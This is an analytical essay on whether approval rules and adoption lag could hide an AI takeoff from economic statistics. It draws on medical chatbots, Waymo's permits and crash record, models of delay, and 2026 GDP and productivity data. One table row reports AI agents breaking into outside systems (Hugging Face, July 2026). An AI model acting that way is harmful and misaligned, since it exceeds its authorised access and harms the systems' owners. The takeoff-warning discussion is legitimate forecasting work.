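The largest medical use of AI may need no approval. According to MedTech Dive, general chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority because their makers do not sell them as medical devices. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. In one study that MedTech Dive cites, nearly a quarter of chatbot users had used a chatbot for their mental health.

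People can describe their symptoms to a chatbot, upload test results and ask about treatments, and the model that answers may be more capable than any the FDA has cleared. The law still stops the chatbot from ordering a test or writing a prescription, and hospitals cannot rely on it as they would on a cleared device. But the public did not have to wait for permission to start using it for medical advice, which is a serious difficulty for the claim that approval keeps medical AI out of sight.

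Very little of this chatbot use appears in economic output, for reasons unrelated to approval. Output statistics mostly count what people pay for, and these answers are free. If someone consults a chatbot instead of paying $150 to see a doctor, measured output falls by $150 unless another patient takes the appointment. Even a large improvement in access to medical advice could therefore leave health spending flat or slightly lower. The number of users would be a better warning sign than output.

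The FDA could still require approval for chatbots later. Its August paper acknowledges that specific medical instructions are no less directive when a chatbot also tells users to talk to their doctor, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts this point. Some patient advocates want the agency to oversee chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. If it did, it would be restricting a use that millions of people had already openly adopted.

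## Robotaxis: the same technology under different permit rules

Medical AI products vary so much that it is hard to separate the effects of slow approval from those of a weak product. Robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) allow a cleaner comparison because Waymo runs much the same technology in states with very different permit rules. The comparison is still not a true experiment, since Waymo chooses its cities and they differ in streets, weather and demand as well as law.

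Arizona lets a company run driverless cars once it declares in writing that they meet the state's requirements. In 2017, Texas passed a law that allowed driverless cars on the road without a special permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. Since May 2026, commercial operators in Texas have needed a state authorisation, which relies mainly on the company's own declarations.

California requires two approvals for paid robotaxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

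New York City has no driverless service, and Waymo's permits to test there lapsed at the end of March 2026. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the lack of service to opposition from local politicians, unions and the taxi lobby. In January the state's governor proposed legalising commercial pilots everywhere except the city, then withdrew the proposal.

| Place | Approval before driverless service | First riders from the public | Open to everyone |
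|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Company's declaration | By October 2020 | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | Two state agencies | Paid rides allowed August 2023 | June 2024 |
| Dallas | None until May 2026 | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | None until May 2026 | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | None until May 2026 | February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| San Diego | Two state agencies | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
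| New York City | No route to approval | None | None |

San Francisco got paid driverless rides 34 months after driverless rides in Phoenix opened to everyone, but the commission's review accounts for only about eight of those months. The commission set its rules for paid rides in November 2020, and Waymo applied in December 2022. Waymo spent some of the time in between getting earlier permits and some learning to drive in a harder city.

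Texas is stronger evidence that permits were not the main obstacle. Driverless taxis were legal there for more than eight years before Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public riders in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Even then, Waymo admitted people gradually from a waiting list. San Antonio had a head start of about six months on San Diego, yet both cities opened to everyone on the same day, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post of 14 October.

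California has also become Waymo's largest market, even though the company needs permits from two agencies there. Waymo reports 271 million miles driven with no human driver up to June 2026, including about 150 million in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas and 92 million in Phoenix. The California market's size, wealth and closeness to Waymo's headquarters evidently outweighed the burden of getting the permits.

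### The wait for San Diego

California's records show the exact length of one approval delay. On 21 November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo to operate without drivers in much more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo could not charge passengers in the new areas until the commission approved an updated passenger safety plan, which it did 266 days later, on 14 August 2026. Waymo had been through the same two steps for smaller expansions in 2024 and 2025.

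| DMV approval | Days until Waymo filed | Days of commission review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2024 | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| 17 March 2025 | 9 | 54 | 63 |
| 21 November 2025 | 68 | 198 | 266 |

Waymo took 68 of the 266 days to file. The commission's staff then took 93 days to ask for more information about children riding alone and what happens to passengers when the service breaks down. Waymo answered in 14 days, and approval took another 91.

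San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee had objected that the cars might block trolley tracks and would take work from taxi drivers. The commission ruled that neither objection was a valid ground for protest, because it had already settled those policy questions. In *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a columnist for the free-market R Street Institute who is critical of Californian bureaucracy still called the decision fairly rapid by the state's standards.

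The first public riders in San Diego took their trips on 1 September, only 18 days after the approval, according to KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). Waymo itself was not ready much before mid-2026, so the permit does not explain the whole wait. When the DMV gave its approval in November, the company was already planning to start in San Diego in mid-2026, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported. On 8 July, Vigil (2026) reported in *Waymo nearly ready to launch driverless service in San Diego* that Waymo's cars had been driving around the city for more than a year, always with a person at the wheel, and that the company was about to remove that person and carry its own employees first.

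On the generous assumption that Waymo could have admitted the public on 8 July, the commission's review made San Diego's passengers wait an extra 55 days. During the 229 days between the DMV's approval and 8 July, the company was doing work it had to do anyway. Waymo might have prepared faster had it expected an earlier permit, so 55 days is not a strict upper limit. The figure also leaves out the DMV's review, which came before the 266 days began.

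The timing of Waymo's launches outside California suggests that the real delay was small. On one day in July, Waymo announced that it would soon remove the human drivers in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. San Diego, Tampa and Denver then got their first public riders on the same day, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), while Las Vegas had to wait longer. The California commission has no power over the other three cities. Waymo may have held some cities back to announce them together, but if a permit had delayed San Diego by most of a year, the city should have been well behind.

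In most of the newly approved territory, the permit changed nothing at first, and the wait after approval was adoption lag. Waymo was still testing in Sacramento when the approval came, and eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports that the company needed time to set up depots and charging stations.

The record partly supports Yudkowsky on one point. In California, a new area or vehicle can require a new round of approval, and the latest round took more than four times as long as the one before. Christiano had hoped that improvements would reach the public quickly once regulators allowed self-driving cars.

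### The crash record

An approval delay matters only if the product works. In 2021 Shulman thought Waymo was not yet as safe as human drivers. By 2026 it was, at least on city streets.

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes.

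Waymo's own comparison covers all 271 million miles and looks at more serious outcomes.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has an interest in the result, and the human benchmark involves some judgement. The company raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters a great deal in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is more than three times as high as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only slightly higher.

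The cars often travel empty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles would produce only about three at the national rate.

Both comparisons leave out freeways. The IIHS study covers a period when Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeway crashes. IIHS' president therefore said the cars were safer than people "on a limited scale".

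### The freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" to the public and barred them from every freeway in California, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

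The company already knew about the problem. It had stopped freeway rides in May over the same fault, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It then changed the software and returned to the freeways in the summer. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for a decision.

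The cars did not work well enough on freeways, even after a recall and a repair. That failure is the best argument in the robotaxi record for caution by regulators. If California had treated the cars as finished in 2025 and waived all further checks, it would have put road workers at risk.

The episode is weaker evidence for approval in advance. California had reviewed the cars before they drove on freeways but did not catch the fault. Wider use revealed it, and the DMV acted within six days of the first November incident. This monitoring after approval depended on having enough cars on the road for a rare failure to show up.

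The ban also affected cities outside the California DMV's authority. Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami too while it reviewed its performance. This weakens Christiano's point about permissive jurisdictions, because when one company supplies every place with the same software, a fault or ban in one place can lead it to withdraw the service everywhere.

### Can an ordinary person buy one?

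Yudkowsky suggested in 2021 that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. This can't be settled while the world still exists, but it includes two claims about the present, that the cars would be slow to go on sale and that regulators would cause the delay.

The first claim has held up well. Waymo sells rides in 15 American cities, and no carmaker sells the public a car that can drive itself wherever a person could. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the best-known system for private cars, requires the driver to watch the road. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz began selling Americans a system that lets the driver look away, but only in slow traffic on certain freeways in California and Nevada.

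The reason is mostly engineering. The United States does not approve new car models before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. Those standards are an obstacle to cars with no steering wheel, but a self-driving car can have one. A company with a finished self-driving car could have sold it in Texas at any time since 2017.

Waymo's service also relies on things a private owner would lack. Its cars keep to roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and it has staff to help when a trip goes wrong and depots to charge and maintain the fleet. A buyer would expect the car to work on any road and would not want to send it back to a depot each night.

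Regulation could still have had an indirect effect, because companies might have put more money into private self-driving cars if they had been sure of selling them in California and New York. But uncertainty about permits has not kept investors away from driverless technology in general, since Waymo alone raised $16 billion in February 2026. Shulman's explanation that the technology was immature fits the record better than Yudkowsky's for private cars, though Yudkowsky's fits better for taxis in New York City.

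### How little the delay can hide

By June 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. At an assumed average fare of $20, that comes to about $520 million a year, or less than 0.002% of American output of roughly $30 trillion. If a 266-day approval delay had prevented all of those rides, the lost sales would have been about $380 million, far too little to notice in the national accounts.

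Even these figures overstate the effect on output. Many passengers would otherwise have paid for a taxi with a driver, so their fares only move from one company to another. The gain to the economy is the labour saved, minus the cost of the extra equipment and support staff.

A sector 50 times as large would have sales of $26 billion, still under 0.1% of American output. Approval delays could hide more than that only if driverless cars were capable of taking over a large share of all driving and permits were the main obstacle. In the cities that IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile that a Waymo drove itself. Two of those cities, Phoenix and Austin, are in states that required almost no permission.

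## Estimating how much approval delay hides

Robotaxis are too small an industry to hide a takeoff, but approval delays would matter more if AI became valuable in many regulated industries at once. How much the delays would hide depends on how long approval takes, how much of AI's value has to wait for it, and how fast that value is growing. The evidence is fairly good on the length of the delay, but there is only some on the share of value affected and very little on the rate of growth. Any calculation is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, but it can show which assumptions matter.

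### What carries over from drugs

Drug trials have to wait to see how people respond to the drug, while companies test most medical AI on stored records and the FDA typically reviews it in about five months. The multi-year delays in the drug research are therefore too long to use as estimates for most medical software.

Some software still needs slow tests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it could appear accurate by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. A trial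 in working hospitals could have exposed the problem, but it would have taken far longer than a test on stored records.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about driving. The program AlphaZero mastered chess after only hours of play against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice and improvement because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Companies would have needed most of those years for development with or without a permit.

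Better AI might shorten the tests themselves. The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu disagree about this in a 2023 debate (*The Great Inflection?*). Besiroglu expects advanced AI to run many experiments at once, get more information from each, and replace some with predictions, such as whether a drug is toxic. Clancy considers this speculative, since some tests have to wait for natural processes. Even if Besiroglu is right, the approval delay would shrink only if regulators accepted the new kinds of evidence.

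A three-year approval delay usually just moves a drug's benefits back by three years, but an AI model may be obsolete by the time it is approved. Researchers often measure AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-year delay spans ten doublings. A company that applied with a model capable of one-hour tasks would get its approval when the newest models could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

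The company would avoid this if it could put newer models into an already approved product. The FDA's change control plans allow some updates of this kind, but most AI devices authorised in 2024 did not have such a plan.

### A delay on part of the gain

Suppose that AI's potential gain, meaning the extra output it could produce if every use were legal at once, doubles every T years. A share s of that gain has to wait L years for approval, and the rest is free to appear immediately. The visible gain is then the potential gain multiplied by

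(1 − s) + s × 2^(−L/T)

The second term is small when progress is fast, because the regulated uses run on technology that is L years old. The visible gain reaches any given size later than it would have without approval rules, by

D = T × log2(1 / [(1 − s) + s × 2^(−L/T)])

If the gain doubles every year and approval delays 30% of it by three years, the regulated uses are three doublings behind and produce an eighth of their potential. The visible gain is about 74% of the potential gain. At that rate of growth, it reaches any given level about five months later than it would without the approval delay. This table gives the delay in the economic signal for other values, with the gain still doubling every year.

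| Share of the gain affected | One-year approval delay | Three-year approval delay | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 30% | 2.8 months | 5.3 months | 6.2 months |
| 50% | 5.0 months | 10.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 75% | 8.1 months | 18.5 months | 24.0 months |

Permanently banning 30% of the gain delays the signal by only about a month more than delaying it by three years does, because the other 70% keeps doubling. Deterrence therefore also has a limited effect, since a product that no company develops is equivalent to one that is permanently banned. Hiding the signal for two years would require banning 75% of the gain or delaying 86% of it by three years.

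Slower growth makes the delay longer. If the gain doubles every three years instead of every year, a three-year wait for 30% of it delays the signal by about eight months, and a permanent ban on that 30% delays it by about 19 months. But however slowly the gain grows, a temporary wait can't delay the signal by more than s × L, the average wait across all uses, which is 0.9 years in this example, or just under 11 months.

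This greatly narrows the conditions under which approval delays make a timely warning late. The gap between useful and dangerous AI must fall within a certain range, which is three years wide for a single product that waits three years but only about five months wide for the whole economy.

The calculation assumes that AI's value is spread over many uses from the start. If the first really valuable use were a drug that needed approval before sale, the open share would be zero and the signal would be late by the full L. The calculation also makes the convenient assumption that doubling is smooth.

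### How much of the economy waits for approval

The FDA estimates in a fact sheet that the products it regulates account for about 21 cents of every dollar American consumers spend. That is far more than the share that needs prior approval, because it includes food and tobacco. Companies can sell cosmetics and dietary supplements without prior approval, according to an older FDA overview. A farm that uses AI to grow lettuce sells a product the FDA regulates, but does not need its permission to use the AI.

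Measures of output give a lower figure. According to FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), private education, health care and social assistance together produced 8.7% of American output in the second quarter of 2026, the same share as a year earlier. Much of the work in those industries, including billing, scheduling and most teaching, needs no approval. But the figure leaves out drug manufacturers and driverless vehicles.

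Finance and insurance produced another 7.9% in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Regulators supervise banks closely, but a bank generally does not need a permit for each new piece of software. A survey of American firms in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that very large firms in finance, information and professional services were among the heaviest users of AI, with adoption rates of 50–60%. Counting all of finance as closed to AI would therefore be a large overestimate.

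Occupational licences are the broadest measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 21.6% of employed Americans held a government licence.

| Occupation | Share with a government licence |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71.3% |
| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% |
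| Transport and moving materials | 15.6% |
| Computing and mathematics | 6.4% |

A licence usually restricts who may do the work more than which tools they may use, so it blocks the gain from replacing professionals but leaves much of the gain from helping them. Some people also hold licences that their current jobs do not require. For both reasons, 21.6% is too high an estimate of s.

The estimate could be too low for other reasons. Many licensed professionals earn more than average and supervise people without licences, so their work may account for more than 21.6% of output. Permits for buildings and power lines, which Dourado emphasises, could also limit what AI adds to industries where few workers are licensed. A plausible range for s is perhaps 10% to 25%, so 30% is a fairly generous assumption. If the gain doubles every year and approval takes three years, a share of 8.7% delays the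 signal by about six weeks, and a share of 21.6% by less than four months.

These are shares of the present economy, whereas s is a share of AI's gain. The two would match only if AI helped every industry equally. So far AI has been especially useful for computer programming, which needs few licences. This means s is probably lower at the start of a takeoff than it would be later, when AI could do more physical work and provide more medical care.

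### Industries that depend on one another

The first model adds up gains in different industries as if they were independent. But industries need each other's output, and a laboratory that designs drugs ten times faster gains much less than that if each trial still takes as long as before. Clancy compares the problem to an assembly line where the slowest worker limits everyone.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative costs change. At zero, producers need inputs in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that replacement is easier. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for machines and labour in the United States. Suppose that 0.5, near the low end, also applies between industries. If 70% of the economy is open to AI and 30% is closed, total output relative to today is

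Y = 1 / (0.7/A + 0.3/B)

where A is productivity in the open industries and B is productivity in the closed ones, both relative to today. With B fixed at 1, output can never reach more than 1/0.3, or 3.3 times its present level. The last column of this table uses Erdil and Besiroglu's alternative assumption that workers can move freely into the closed industries.

| Productivity in open industries | Output if nothing is closed | Output with 30% closed | Output with 30% closed, workers free to move |
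|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times today's | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 2 times | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 10 times | 10.00 | 2.70 | 3.68 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.33 | 11.11 |

This strengthens the argument about approval. If AI could raise productivity tenfold everywhere, closing 30% of the economy to it would hold output to 2.7 times its present level. The increase would be 1.7 times today's output instead of 9 times, so the closure would hide 81% of the gain, compared with 30% in the first model.

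The closed 30% would also come to account for 81% of what people spent, because open industries would produce so much so cheaply. Clancy expects something like this even without a ban, because the products of industries that AI transforms may become cheap and make up little of total output. Andreessen's prediction about expensive regulated sectors depends on the same effect.

Even so, the economy could double once, when the open industries become 3.5 times as productive. A second doubling, to four times present output, would require workers to move or the closed industries to improve. But Christiano's test requires only one four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. To prevent any doubling, approval rules would have to close at least half the economy, or about 71% if workers could move freely.

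The dependence between industries also has little effect early on, when a warning would be most useful. If AI makes the open industries 10% more productive, output rises by 6.8%, instead of the 10% it would rise if no industries were closed. The closed industries hide 32% of the gain, hardly more than in the first model. The effect becomes large only after the open industries have become much more productive. If their productivity doubled every year, total output would grow by 54% in the first year, 37% in the second, 23% in the third and 13% in the fourth. This slowdown could mislead people into thinking that AI was running out of room to improve, but only after they had seen the fastest growth in modern history.

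The results depend heavily on how easily industries and workers adjust. At an elasticity of 0.87, a tenfold improvement in the open industries would raise output to 4.6 times its present level even if no workers moved. Assuming that workers can move freely is optimistic for licensed jobs, because a displaced programmer cannot become a nurse in a few weeks. The ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 is therefore probably between 3.3 and 11 times present output.

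Late approval could also make growth more sudden. Besiroglu points out that when the last tasks holding back production are automated, productivity gains that had built up elsewhere suddenly raise output. In the example with a tenfold gain, opening the closed 30% would raise output from 2.7 to 10 times its present level. If regulators approved everything in one year, output would almost quadruple even though the technology had improved gradually.

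### What quiet statistics should do to belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a takeoff is under way. If it is not, they expect the statistics to show no acceleration with a probability of 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of a boom with some other cause. Let q be the probability that a takeoff would still be invisible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability of a takeoff after seeing no acceleration as

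P = 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7 × 0.95)

The probability falls from 30% to 8% if q is 0.2, but only to 21% if q is 0.6. Someone who would ignore an 8% risk might well prepare for a 21% risk, so the difference could matter for policy.

Approval delay alone is unlikely to raise q that far. Suppose a takeoff is equally likely to become visible at any time in a four-year period, and 80% of the period has passed. Then q is 0.2. A five-month delay moves the whole period back and raises q to about 0.31, so the probability of a takeoff after quiet statistics is 12% instead of 8%. Raising q to 0.6 would require a delay of about 19 months. In the first model, with the gain doubling every year, a delay that long would require a permanent ban on two-thirds of AI's gain.

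A five-month delay in the economic signal could still matter if dangerous capabilities improved much faster than economic output. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the longest tasks that models could do would become almost three times as long in that time.

### Delays that affect every industry

Adoption lag hides more than approval delay does because it affects every use of AI. If businesses across the economy take an extra A years to start using a new system, the signal arrives A + D years late. A lag of just over six months therefore hides as much as a permanent ban on 30% of AI's gain. A two-year lag hides nearly five times as much as the three-year approval delay in the first model.

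Narayanan and Kapoor think such lags will last for decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow change in how people and organisations work. Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators had little effect on productivity statistics, and very little of that delay came from waiting for approval. Factory owners gained much more once they reorganised their buildings around production lines, which also required different training and management.

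They see the same pattern in early figures for generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In May 2026, 62% of individuals used it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Firms have adopted AI more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT.

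These are some of the least regulated jobs a business does, so approval can't explain why most firms had not adopted AI for them. Some firms may have had no good use for it, and others may not yet have reorganised their work. Fortune (2026) reports Goldman Sachs data showing that investment in AI hardware is growing faster than investment in computers and communications did at the same stage of the 1990s boom, while investment in reorganising work seems to be growing more slowly than it did then. Official statistics may miss some of the investment in reorganising work. A survey by the Atlanta Federal Reserve implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on things such as training and new processes in 2026.

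Adoption and approval partly overlap as explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor count FDA supervision among the reasons that AI spreads slowly in high-risk work. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. But their argument would hold even if every approval rule were repealed, because offices and factories would still need to reorganise.

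Forecasts by AI researchers also imply a long gap between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year difference is much larger than the 10 to 15 years by which rewording a question can change the answers. But these forecasts are unstable. The previous year's survey gave dates that were 13 and 48 years later, respectively.

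### Whether capable AI speeds its own adoption

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, expects much faster adoption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital had to buy the older sepsis tools, connect them to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot and type in a treatment plan. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Medicine and law are the two most heavily licensed fields in the table above, yet these professionals did not wait for their institutions to approve the software.

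Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The surveys of doctors differ so much partly because "clinical decisions" covers far more than second opinions on a diagnosis.

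Both sides can be right about what they measure. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, reaching about 53% of the population within three years. But many people using AI a little may add less to output than a few businesses rebuilding their work around it. Stanford HAI also estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay for it, and output statistics do not count these benefits.

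Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on AI's visible economic effects up to early 2026, because adoption was shallow even where no permit was needed. The lag could still shrink as AI improves, as Christiano argued. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this means AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

If better AI does shorten adoption lag, approval will account for more of the remaining delay. With a two-year adoption lag and the five-month effect from the first model, approval causes 18% of the 29-month total delay. If adoption takes only three months, approval causes 64% of the total, but the total is only about eight months. Approval rules would then be the main reason for the delay, but the open industries would still give a fairly prompt warning.

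The dispute also affects whether a late warning is dangerous. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be the most important users. AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own models, so the group expects them to face few obstacles in using AI to build better AI. Dangerous capabilities could then develop inside these companies while the rest of the economy was still adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. If so, slow adoption would delay much of the danger along with the economic signs. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

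## What economic statistics and other public signs show

By December 2026, measures of what AI could do had risen far faster than measures of its effect on the economy. This table gives the latest American figures and shows whether a new AI ability needs approval before it can affect each one.

| Sign | Latest reading | Is prior approval in the way? | Has it moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 4.3% annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | In some industries | Up, but within the normal range |
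| Output per hour worked | Up 2.4% over the year | In some industries | Barely |
| Investment in computing equipment | 37.4% annual rate, third quarter | Only for buildings and power supply | Up sharply |
| Businesses using AI | About 25% in October 2026 | For some uses | Up from 17% in November 2025 |
| Businesses reporting that AI changed their headcount | About 4% | In some industries | No |
| Time horizon of public models | Up to 27 hours | No | Up from about 1 hour in March 2025 |
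| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | No | Up from 2.5% in October 2025 |
| Famous open problems in mathematics | AI solved several in 2026 | No | Yes |
| AI agents breaking into outside systems | Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Yes |

The signs that can change without approval have moved most, as we would expect if approval delays were holding back the others. But most of them can also change before businesses adopt AI, since a model can set a record on a test without any business reorganising its work. So we can't tell from the table alone how much of the difference is due to approval delays and how much to slow adoption.

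### One fast quarter

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government had first estimated 3.4%. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1%, so the quarter was good but not extraordinary. Christiano's test requires growth averaging 18.9% a year for four years.

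An annual rate is how much output would grow if a quarter's growth continued for a year. The 4.3% rate for the third quarter of 2026 means output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. The rate had also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.2% by the fourth. The four quarters to September 2026 had annual rates of 0.2%, 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%, which together give growth of about 2.3% over the year, below the long-run average.

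The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%, then revised it to 1.6%, 2.1%, and finally 2.5%. Early in a gradual takeoff, AI might add a few tenths of a percentage point to growth, and revisions of this size would easily hide it.

### What AI investment added

The first estimate for the third quarter shows where the growth came from. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives the contributions of consumer spending and trade, and *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the contribution of inventories, the goods that companies hold but have not yet sold. Subtracting these contributions from total growth gives the combined contribution of everything else.

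| Component | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | +2.5 |
| Inventories | +1.6 |
| Business investment, housing and government | +2.6 |
| Trade | −3.3 |
| Total | 3.4 |

*US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%. Within that, spending on information-processing equipment grew by 37.4%, software by 9.6%, and research and development by 7.5%. Business investment makes up roughly a seventh of American output, so it contributed about 1.8 percentage points to economic growth. AI accounts for only part of that, since spending on industrial equipment also rose by 24.7%.

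Subtracting imports then removes much of AI's contribution to measured output. Statisticians measure what a country produces by adding up what people and companies buy, so they have to subtract purchases from abroad. If an American company buys $1 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by $1 million, and American output does not change. Only the work done in the United States counts, such as constructing the building, installing the machines and writing the software.

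Lichtenberg notes that the government estimated spending on information-processing equipment mainly from import data, which suggests that foreign factories made much of the equipment. AI equipment explains only part of the 3.3-point loss from trade, because exports also fell and Americans imported other things. The exact net contribution of AI investment can't be calculated, but it must be less than 1.8 points, and Econbrowser calls it "more modest" than the spending suggests. The production appears in the statistics of the countries that make the chips, so anyone looking for a takeoff in American output alone would miss it, for reasons unrelated to approval rules.

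Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.31% of American output, according to TechInformed. The first four planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). If they spent $740 billion again in 2027, they would be building just as much but adding almost nothing to that year's growth. Economists at Goldman Sachs wrote in October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom".

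### Expected use and achieved use

Companies order chips to serve customers they hope to have later. Investment therefore reflects what investors expect AI to do, while the effects AI has already had show up in productivity and sales. Spending would be equally high at the start of a takeoff and in a bubble about to burst.

Even so, the spending tests Christiano's prediction that trillions of dollars would go into AI, which did not fit Yudkowsky's model. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but it is still much closer to what Christiano expected. Investors evidently do not believe that regulators will prevent companies from profiting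 from AI.

### Productivity

If AI were doing a large share of people's work, output per hour should rise quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Output grew while hours worked did not change. The first estimate, reported in November by Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 3.6%.

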